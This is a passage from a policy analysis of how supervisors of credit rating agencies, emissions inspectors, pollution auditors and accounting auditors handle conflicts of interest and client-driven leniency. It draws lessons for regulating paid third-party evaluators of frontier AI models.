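The SEC adopted its limit on client revenue in 2007. Some commenters wanted agencies to be allowed to manage this conflict instead of being banned from having it. The SEC disagreed because, as it later recalled (SEC, 2026), a client that large could exercise substantial influence, and an agency would find it hard to stay impartial when losing the client would hurt its income so much. The same argument applies to Marlow, whose dependence on a client is six times the SEC's limit.

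Frontier AI evaluators could hardly meet such a limit. To keep every client below 10% of revenue, a firm funded entirely by the parties it tests needs at least 11 clients, and Marlow has four. The SEC has dealt with a milder version of this problem by granting temporary exemptions. It exempted two small agencies when they first registered in 2008, then exempted their successors, Kroll and Morningstar, in 2011 and 2012 so that they could compete with the large agencies in rating commercial mortgage securities, a market with few issuers. The SEC extended both of the later exemptions twice to give the firms time to find more clients. An AI regulator could do the same for new evaluators and set a date by which each must reduce its dependence on large clients or build up a reserve.

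In 2013 the SEC revoked the registration of Egan-Jones, a small American agency, for asset-backed and government securities, with a right to reapply after 18 months. No agency had lost recognition before, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*, in the trade publication Risk.net. In 2022 the SEC found that Egan-Jones had willfully broken the 10% rule. The agency neither admitted nor denied the finding. According to the SEC order, its founder, Sean Egan, owned all its shares, ran the company and headed the ratings group at the time of the conduct, and also chaired the board for most of that period.

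In December 2025 Egan-Jones asked for an exemption from the rule because an insurance company had requested so many extra ratings before the end of the year that it would exceed the limit. The SEC refused in March 2026, reasoning that Egan-Jones already had a broad range of clients and had known about the rule since 2007. The SEC was also concerned that most of the agency's commissioned ratings are private. Usually only the client sees them, so other investors can't point out a suspicious one.

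On the same day, the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones should regain the two registration classes it had lost in 2013. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) raised doubts about the agency's financial and managerial resources, "particularly in light of findings from prior Section 15E annual examinations". According to Egan-Jones (2026), the SEC declined the application in August, but the agency keeps its other registrations and expects to resolve the concerns. Examination findings can therefore affect an agency years later, even when the published summaries don't name it.

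Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones defends resources after SEC questions ratings ability* (2026) reports that Egan-Jones rated more than 3,000 private credit deals in 2025 with about 20 analysts. That is about three new deals per analyst every week, on top of any checks on older ones, so the doubts about resources are easy to understand. Egan replied that when the two largest agencies change their ratings of big public companies, they move toward his firm's unsolicited ratings about 85% of the time. That may be a good record, but it covers only unsolicited ratings, so it is little evidence of the quality of ratings that a client paid for and nobody else can see.

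Whether clients influenced those ratings is unresolved. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that SEC enforcement lawyers were investigating possible improper commercial influence at the firm. The SEC's refusals in 2026 didn't stop Egan-Jones from rating private deals for insurers, where such influence would matter most.

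### ESMA's investigations

In the European Union, rating agencies must register with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which took over their supervision from national authorities in 2011. With a single supervisor, no agency can benefit from a lenient national authority, as some notified bodies could before the PIP reforms.

ESMA directs its investigations by risk and doesn't have to examine every agency fully each year. It can demand records, interview staff and inspect offices. According to ESMA's *Sanctions and Enforcement*, supervisors who find serious signs of a breach pass the case to an independent investigating officer within ESMA, who gathers evidence, hears the agency's response and sends findings to the Board of Supervisors. The board hears the agency again before making its own decision. It can issue a public notice, withdraw the agency's registration or order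 it to end the breach, but it can fine the agency only if the breach was negligent or intentional.

ESMA fined several Nordic banks for issuing credit ratings without authorization, but it had to cancel the fines on four of them because an appeal board found no negligence, as GlobalCapital reported in *Esma cancels 'shadow ratings' fine for Nordic banks*. The banks still received public notices.

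The latest fine on a rating agency was €2,145,000, which ESMA (2026) imposed on Moody's German company for four breaches after it failed to give ESMA complete, accurate and up-to-date data. According to ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors to adopt supervisory measures* (2026), the company answered the investigating officer in December 2025 and the board made its decision on 30 June 2026. These last stages took about seven months, much less time than OSHA took to refuse Electro-Test.

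Unlike the SEC's yearly summaries, ESMA's published decisions name the agency, though ESMA removes confidential parts.

### Sanctions and the agencies' revenue

The table lists major sanctions in the US and Europe, including two settlements with the Justice Department, which doesn't supervise rating agencies but can sue them for fraud.

| Year | Authority | Agency | Breach or allegation | Sanction |
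|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | SEC | Egan-Jones | Misstatements about its experience when it applied for two rating classes | Lost both classes, with a right to reapply after 18 months |
| 2015 | SEC, New York and Massachusetts | S&P | Misleading investors about its ratings of commercial mortgage securities | $77 million and a one-year break from part of that market |
| 2015 | Justice Department and states | S&P | Inflated ratings before the crisis | $1.375 billion |
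| 2017 | Justice Department and states | Moody's | Inflated ratings before the crisis | $864 million |
| 2019 | ESMA | Fitch | New ratings despite a conflict involving a large shareholder | €5.13 million |
| 2021 | ESMA | Moody's (five companies) | Shareholder conflicts and poor disclosure of them | €3.70 million |
| 2022 | SEC | Egan-Jones and its founder | Included rating a client above the 10% limit | About $2 million |
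| 2024 | ESMA | Scope | Weak internal controls and conflicts of interest | €2.20 million |
| 2024 | SEC | Six agencies | Failure to keep staff's electronic messages | $49 million in total |
| 2026 | ESMA | Moody's Germany | Incomplete and inaccurate data sent to ESMA | €2.15 million |

S&P's ratings business earned about $2.5 billion in 2014. The settlement with the Justice Department equaled more than half of that year's revenue, while the $77 million equaled about 11 days of revenue. In both cases the authorities acted after the conduct had misled investors, and the largest payments came from lawsuits rather than routine examinations.

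ESMA's fines are much smaller. Its ten fines on registered agencies since 2014 total about €18 million. The latest, on Moody's German company, was less than 0.1% of the roughly $3.8 billion in revenue that Moody's ratings business earned in 2024, although the German company earns only part of that. ESMA must use a formula set by EU law to calculate its fines. The law also caps a fine at 20% of the agency's yearly turnover, which is too high to explain why these fines have been so low.

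For a large agency, the publicity and the cost of fixing its controls probably matter more than the fine. A small firm such as Marlow could hardly pay a €2 million fine, which is more than twice its reserve.

### Did supervision improve the ratings?

Breach counts don't measure whether ratings became more accurate. The best-known attempt to measure this, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), compares corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act passed in July 2010. It uses data from 2006 to 2012 and controls for the companies' finances and the state of the economy.

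Ratings became harsher but no more accurate. The odds that a bond had a speculative rating (below investment grade) were about 1.2 times as high after the Act. False warnings, meaning speculative ratings for companies that didn't default within a year, also became more common. Bond and share prices reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to agencies protecting their reputations, since people blame an agency much more for missing a default than for being too pessimistic.

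The study raises a serious concern about legal pressure, but it is weak evidence about the effects of examinations. The Act also made it easier to sue rating agencies, which could explain their caution by itself. The SEC published its first summary of yearly examinations in September 2011, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, and the Office of Credit Ratings opened only in June 2012, after the study's data end. The study covers ordinary corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities on which the agencies had failed badly. And because the Act applied to all the major agencies at once, the study has no unaffected group to compare them with.

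Later work is mixed. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2017) found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, even though investors seemed to rely on them less. Either regulation or the agencies' embarrassment could explain the improvement. *Regulating rating agencies* (Jones, Alsakka, ap Gwilym and colleagues, 2022) found that ratings of European financial institutions became more conservative after the EU's reforms, which fits the American result.

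None of this shows that yearly examinations made ratings more accurate, which would be hard to show. Keeping good records and separating analysts from sales staff are worthwhile if they prevent an occasional bad rating, but an effect that small could easily be undetectable in market-wide data.

AI evaluators might become more cautious too. An evaluator that feared punishment only for missing a danger could report "possible serious risk" for every model, making its reports as uninformative as the downgrades that investors stopped reacting to. Excess caution is probably less harmful than the current incentive to please developers, but a supervisor should check for false alarms as well as missed dangers.

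### Examining procedures without dictating ratings

The law limits both supervisors. The SEC may not regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. It tells investors that its staff don't assess the quality of an agency's ratings, models or methods, and that registration is not a "seal of approval". Its examiners therefore have no grounds to object if an agency faithfully follows a poor method.

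EU law likewise forbids ESMA and other public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or with rating methods. But it also requires methods to be rigorous, systematic and tested against past results, and ESMA may check that they are. In 2020, for example, ESMA fined Scope €640,000 for breaches that included failing to apply one of its methods systematically. ESMA can tell an agency that it hasn't shown its method works, but it can't prescribe another.

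The case for the limit is strongest when a government has an interest in the result. Agencies rate governments' own debt, and two of the cases on ESMA's list involved ratings of France and Slovenia. A government that could dictate the method could make its borrowing look safer. Governments also buy AI models, promote national companies and sometimes quarrel with developers, so an official might want an evaluator to soften or exaggerate a finding. A prescribed test method would also become outdated quickly and make every evaluator miss the same things. An evaluator that missed a danger could blame the regulator who had approved its method.

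However, procedures are a poor guide to the quality of a capability test. Suppose Marlow's manual limits work on prompts to one week, and its staff always stop on time. An examiner applying the American rule would find perfect compliance, even if a second week regularly doubled the model's score. Investors can at least compare past ratings with defaults, but if an evaluator underestimates a model's ability to help with a weapon, the error may go uncorrected until someone uses the weapon.

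Outsiders also tend to treat registration as proof of quality, whatever the supervisor tells them. American state insurance regulators, through their national association, the NAIC, use ratings to decide how much capital insurers must hold. They accepted any agency registered with the SEC without further criteria. According to the SEC, the NAIC recognized that this could amount to "blind reliance". In 2024 the NAIC adopted a process for replacing a rating it considers unreasonable with its own assessment. Because it is a user of ratings, it can reject one without ordering the agency to change anything.

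A similar division would suit AI evaluators. No public authority should be able to order an evaluator to change a finding, but a supervisor should be free to judge whether the method works. Assessors under ISO/IEC 17025 already check whether a laboratory has validated its methods, so copying the American limit would give AI evaluators weaker supervision than an accredited water-testing laboratory gets. If the supervisor thinks Marlow's one-week limit is too short, it could have another team test the same model for longer and publish both scores, without changing Marlow's conclusion.

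## What competition does to certifiers' strictness

The SEC exempted Kroll and Morningstar from its 10% limit so that they could compete with the large rating agencies. Regulators often hope that competition will improve assessments, but it may not if the companies paying for them just want to pass.

The argument that competition makes assessors lenient has four premises:

- Clients choose their assessor.
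- Clients prefer to pass.
- Clients can tell which assessors are lenient.
- The people who rely on the results cannot.

If all four are true, lenient assessors gain clients and strict ones lose them, and nobody else notices. Each new competitor gives a disappointed client another assessor to hire. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed research on financial auditors, supply-chain auditors and private inspectors in government programs. They found that assessors were more lenient where they faced more competition. Assessors were also more lenient when they had a long relationship with the client, could sell it other services, were paid directly by it or had little training.

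### Car inspections in New York

The best evidence comes from New York State, which licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price, so they can't win customers by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates at garages with more and fewer rivals, adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood.

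For each additional rival, a garage's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of tests end in a fail, so this means the garage passed roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the predicted pass rate kept rising up to the sixth rival.

Garages in crowded areas might differ from others for reasons unrelated to competition, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether the effect of nearby rivals on leniency disappeared where the leniency argument predicts it should. Facilities that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch garages when there were rivals nearby, and the effect for their cars was close to zero.

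They also compared cars that were easy to pass dishonestly with cars that were hard to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes in a car's computer, and the inspection rules make this easier for pre-2001 models. Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for those cars and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones.

These comparisons are good evidence that customers' freedom to choose matters, and that customers use it to avoid failing. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The study provides less evidence about whether drivers know beforehand which garages are lenient, because a driver can simply leave after a fail.

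In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, and partly as a result revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Competition was still associated with leniency while these checks were in place.

Competition mostly reduced the number of very strict garages. Of the garages with no rival nearby, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with a nearby rival. Very lenient garages were only slightly more common where there was competition, and that difference could be due to chance. Garages in their first year of testing reacted to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, presumably because they had few regular customers and most new garages closed within two years.

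### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how S&P and Moody's responded when Fitch became a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. From 1995–2000 to 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in the main transport industries. Because Fitch's growth varied by industry, Becker and Milbourn could compare industries while controlling for fixed differences between them and any trend common to all.

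When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings of companies rose by an average of 0.19 steps, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. With controls for each company's finances, the figure was closer to one in nine and less statistically certain. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. This supports the premise that clients' preferences influence ratings.

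Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with investment-grade ratings to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Companies had less choice here than drivers do in New York. S&P and Moody's rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so an issuer can add a rating from Fitch but can't avoid a harsh one from S&P. Becker and Milbourn therefore prefer another explanation, which is that an agency gives accurate ratings partly to protect the reputation that brings it future business, and competition makes that business less valuable. If they are right, competition can make assessors less careful even when clients can't shop around.

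Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The disagreement is about why Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. If whatever attracted Fitch to an industry also raised ratings there, competition wasn't the cause. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by using only the growth they could predict from Fitch's 1995 share, but that works only if the 1995 share had no other link to later ratings.

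The evidence from government credit ratings is also unclear. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business. The evidence from ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence from garages.

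### Who pays supplier auditors

Many brands have auditors visit their suppliers' factories to look for child labor, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. In *Monitoring global supply chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They compared audits of the same factory with one another.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and managers at the auditing company said this decision didn't depend on a factory's record. The study therefore comes fairly close to isolating the effect of payment. It doesn't test competition, because one company did every audit and the factories had seldom chosen it. The effect might be larger where the factory both chooses and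 pays the auditor.

Auditors' training and previous work at the factory also mattered. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so about four courses made as much difference as who paid for the audit. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations.

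*Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) used data from a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The equivalent of the brand would be a hospital or government department that tested an AI model before buying it. Unlike the factory, the buyer suffers if its auditor misses something. An AI developer is in the factory's position, so the finding doesn't mean that a developer's internal testers would be better than Marlow.

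### Thin evidence on certifiers and notified bodies

Almost no one has measured how competition affects ISO certifiers. *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* links apparent flaws in ISO 9001 audits to growing competition, but relies on an earlier paper for this. For *Audit fees and auditor independence*, Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2014) interviewed 36 people involved in ISO 14001 (environmental management) certification in Canada. They knew of no earlier study that focused on auditors' financial dependence in this type of certification.

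About 55% of the interviewees thought that being paid by clients did not harm auditors' independence. About a quarter thought it could, and one of them, an auditor who also managed a consulting firm, estimated that certifiers stretch the limits in 30% of cases. Nobody repeated the audits to test these opinions. Many auditors also admitted being more flexible with small companies because those have fewer resources. If they had been afraid of losing valuable clients, they would have been more flexible with large companies.

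Castka (2013), in *Audit and Certification*, surveyed 725 certified organizations in Australia and New Zealand. They rated a certifier's reputation in the industry as one of their main reasons for choosing it, ahead of price. This is mildly encouraging, but the questionnaire did not list leniency as a reason, and a certifier can also have a reputation for being easy to please. About a fifth of the organizations had changed certifier. Among Australian organizations that had changed their ISO 9001 certifier, around 55% had found the previous one difficult to deal with, which might mean slow replies or strict auditors.

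Castka also found that more than 80% of clients were satisfied, with similar scores for different certifiers, and took this as a sign that the system was sound. But satisfaction is poor evidence of strictness, since a lenient auditor's clients would probably be satisfied too.

No study seems to have examined whether notified bodies pass more medical devices when they face more competition. The investigation with the fictitious hip implant found bodies that were eager to please, but it couldn't show that competition was the cause. The number of notified bodies fell sharply after the EU's reforms, but researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of reduced competition because the EU tightened its rules at the same time.

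### When competition helps, and what monopoly costs

Competition can make assessors stricter if the people who use their results can recognize and reward good work. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found positive effects of competition among equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. Investors who use the advice pay for it indirectly, and analysts' mistakes show up quickly because their predictions are short-term. Another study they cite found that ratings of insurers improved when S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. There, the benefit of a second opinion seems to have outweighed any loss of strictness.

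Concern for their reputation may also keep assessors strict when they depend on their clients' fees. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence from 1997 to 2002 that this concern outweighed conflicts of interest at S&P and Moody's. Dogui and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors who depended more on a client's fees were no less likely to qualify their opinion of its accounts. A damaged reputation hurts an assessor more if its clients can switch to a competitor.

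A monopoly doesn't guarantee strictness either. BRE long had no British rival for its large-scale cladding test, and it still accommodated manufacturers. Monopolies also keep out newcomers. MET, for example, waited 15 years to compete with UL and Factory Mutual. If there were only one AI evaluator, nobody would discover if its prompts were bringing out only two-thirds of a model's ability.

It therefore seems better to have several evaluators but stop developers from choosing among them. A regulator could assign evaluators and collect the fees, which would remove most of the reward for leniency. Evaluators could still compete on accuracy if the regulator gave more assignments to those whose results held up when someone repeated the tests.

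### Competition among accreditation bodies

A certifier applying for accreditation is itself a client. If it can choose between accreditation bodies, it may prefer one that sends fewer assessors or accepts weaker corrections. The EU's Regulation 765/2008 bans competition between national accreditation bodies for a similar reason. Its preamble says competition could commercialize accreditation, which would be incompatible with accreditation's role as the last level of control.

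Under the regulation, a certifier can avoid its national accreditation body if that body doesn't offer the relevant accreditation or hasn't passed peer evaluation for it, but not because the body is strict. Large international groups still have some choice of accreditation body, since they can apply through offices in different countries. BSI, for instance, has British, Dutch and American accreditation for certifying AI management systems.

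Accreditation bodies in the United States compete, so applicants can choose another if one is slow or expensive. Peer evaluation is supposed to hold all the bodies to the same standard, but peer evaluators see only a sample of each body's work, so a body slightly more lenient than its rivals could probably pass.

There is very little evidence on whether American accreditation bodies are more lenient. They may be faster, since ANAB was accrediting certifiers of AI management systems the year before UKAS was, but that might reflect either efficiency or haste. Germany merged its accreditation bodies into DAkkS to comply with the EU regulation, so certifiers could be compared before and after the merger, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

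The European model has weaknesses too. UKAS replaced a critical report on BRE after BRE objected, even though UKAS had no British competitor. In Canada, an assessor of certifiers told Dogui and colleagues that the public accreditation body earns money from the organizations it judges. "We have a dilemma here because we are also making decisions," the assessor said.

Banning competition between accreditation bodies removes one of their reasons to be lenient, but they still need outside money or close supervision. An American regulator could get much of the benefit without creating a monopoly if it assigned an accreditation body to each AI evaluator and changed the assignment every few years.

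### How well the argument fits frontier AI

The table compares AI evaluation with the two settings in which researchers have studied competition most directly.

| Premise | New York garages | Corporate bond ratings | Frontier AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients choose the assessor | Yes | Partly; S&P and Moody's rate nearly all public bonds anyway | Usually, and they also control access to the model |
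| Clients prefer to pass | Nearly always | Yes, especially if they have large debts | Often, but few tests have a pass mark yet |
| Clients can tell who is lenient | At least after one test | Yes, because most ratings are public | Yes, often better than anyone else |
| Users of the result cannot | Mostly, though state audits catch some garages | For a few years, until defaults occur | Possibly forever |

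Developers have more control over their evaluators than customers have over certifiers in any of the studies. A garage that fails one driver's car still has many other customers. If 42% of drivers normally return, failing a car cuts the chance of return by 11%, and a returning driver brings in $1,100 a year in repair profit, then each fail costs the garage about $50 a year. If a harsh report raised Marlow's chance of losing its largest client by 5 percentage points, the expected cost would be $180,000 a year in fees. The developer could also refuse to let Marlow test its next model, whereas S&P can rate a company's bonds from public information.

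The small number of evaluators offers little reassurance. In New York the first rival had the largest effect, and Marlow's client could credibly threaten to leave if even one other evaluator were more lenient. For a few dangers, only one evaluator may be able to do the test, which would give it more freedom to be strict, at least until another firm learned how.

Developers are also well placed to recognize leniency. If a developer's own team gets 55% from a model and Marlow reports 40%, the developer knows that Marlow missed something. Customers see only the 40%. Outside researchers can retest a model after its release, and a much higher score would embarrass Marlow, but they can't retest a model that the developer uses only internally. Even if someone used the model to cause harm, investigators might not trace the harm to the model.

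Developers probably care less about passing than drivers do, at least for now. A car that fails needs repairs or a waiver, but OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards, even though the model had broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest network. Some developers also want to know about dangers before their customers find them, and a high hacking score may attract security firms. Developers would care more about passing if a law made a model's release depend on its score. When a government introduces pass marks, it should therefore also stop developers from choosing their evaluators.

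The result for newer cars suggests that leaving less room for leniency would also help. A regulator could set a minimum computing budget, number of tasks and number of days' work on prompts for each test. These minimums would also limit price competition, which AI evaluators face but New York's fixed prices prevent. An evaluator that offers to do a ten-day test in three days is cheaper and more likely to miss something. Minimums can't ensure that a team thinks hard, so the regulator would still need to have some tests repeated. In Gujarat, India, researchers combined repeat checks with assigning pollution auditors at random and paying them centrally.

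## Checks that repeat the auditor's work: Gujarat and US audit inspections

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its air emissions and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper, such as barring audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

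*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analyzing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

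### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half of these, chosen at random, under the new system and left the rest under the old one as a control group. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
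- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually about ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also repeated readings at some control plants so the researchers could compare auditors' accuracy under the two systems.

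Under the old system, audits were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. A reading just under the limit allows a plant to pass without raising suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

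Under the new system that share fell by 81%, to about 5%. But 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges', so some false reporting continued. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

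Plants under the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

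The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Why the accuracy pay doesn't isolate the repeat checks

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from repeating the readings. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business, so the threat of a repeat check would be a weak incentive. If auditors got a higher fee without any checks, they could keep the money and go on inventing results.

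Accuracy pay started a year after the rest of the new system, so reported pollution can be compared before and after. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, presumably because they were cleaning up. At the start of the second year, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. This suggests that linking pay to accuracy made auditors more honest, but the researchers hadn't randomized that change. They had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time, although more audit firms joined the new system that year. They also had to use reported pollution as a stand-in for accuracy, because the colleges hadn't yet visited the control plants.

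Even if the pay did cause the jump, this shows only what the pay added to repeat checks that had already been running for a year, not what the checks would achieve without the pay. The closest evidence on that comes from the control plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. Audit firms reported more accurately at these plants if the colleges had recently repeated readings at one of the firms' clients' plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

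A regulator of AI evaluators would therefore do best to copy the whole Gujarat package, with one change to the bonus. Gujarat rewarded auditors whose readings matched the colleges' repeat readings, but an AI evaluator should still earn the bonus if it brings out more of a model's ability than the supervisor does.

### How the US audit board inspects

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit public companies by reviewing some of their finished audits. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers and interview the audit staff, but they have no direct access to the company's managers or books, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The equivalent in Gujarat would be to read the auditor's notebook without taking a water sample.

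The board inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and otherwise at least once every three years. It picks most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which the board chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A special team picked the other four to study particular topics, such as the outsourcing of audit work. Inspectors looked at only part of each audit.

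If inspectors suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and then send a written comment, to which the firm can reply. The public report names the firm but identifies each client only by a letter and an industry. It describes each serious deficiency, which is a case where the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence. In one Deloitte audit, for instance, the sample used to test part of the client's revenue was too small. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, and the inspectors often can't tell whether they were.

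The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise it publishes the criticisms, as it did in March (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but clients may rely on a badly run auditor for a year without knowing. The public still learns more from this system than from the SEC's summaries on rating agencies or UKAS's sanctions list.

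### A sudden fall in deficiencies

The table shows the share of inspected audits at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) that had a serious deficiency. The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
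|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

EY improved the most, from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to three out of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Two smaller firms that the PCAOB also inspects every year, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. PCAOB staff put the rate for all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

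The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, sees "meaningful progress" in the latest reports (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). Some progress is believable because results were already improving, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this trend explains the whole fall. Extending the recent trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and the odds that chance produced the drop from 20% to 8% are about 1 in 14,000. The post suggests that the board may have removed some of its inspectors' findings after firms objected.

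The evidence for this is circumstantial. The board gave all four firms' reports the same date in 2025, but in 2026 it spread them over nine weeks, with EY's last. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. These challenges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they succeeded. Only a public inquiry revealed that UKAS had softened its report on BRE.

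Firms have more reason to object now because the board is politically weak. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the board was preparing in August 2026 to close its investor advocate's office.

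This evidence doesn't prove that inspectors became more lenient. The 8% rate is less surprising given the 12% rate in 2020, and the high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton are evidence against leniency toward all firms, though not against favoritism toward the largest. Still, the Big Four's rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and changes in auditing alone can hardly explain both that rise and the later fall.

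### Whether inspections improve audits

The board's chairman says inspections have "contributed meaningfully to enhancing audit quality" (Logothetis, in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Deficiency rates can't confirm this, because the board chooses a different mix of audits each year and warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable over time or between firms. Researchers also have no equivalent of Gujarat's control plants. To measure the effect of inspection, they would need comparable auditors whom the board didn't inspect.

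Audits chosen at random would give a fairer picture of whether a firm was improving, but there are too few of them. At Deloitte, inspectors found no serious deficiency in any of the 24 random selections from 2024 and 2025. With a sample that small, the true rate of audits with serious deficiencies could be as high as about 12%.

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems and use reviews of individual audits to corroborate what they find. The argument is that a weak system produces bad audits repeatedly, while a small sample of files gives only a partial view of the firm. That is reasonable, and Logothetis has promised to keep reviewing files and perhaps to review more of them. But UKAS also concentrated on procedures before the Grenfell fire, and missed bad judgments about products. The change could also leave the public with less information, because the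 law keeps criticisms of these systems private at first.

### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would open

Checking files also works only if nobody tampers with them. Cynthia Holder led inspections at the board before moving in 2015 to KPMG, which had done badly in inspections for several years. Prosecutors said Holder passed KPMG confidential inspection plans while still at the board, and later got a former colleague there to send lists of the audits the board was about to inspect (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*).

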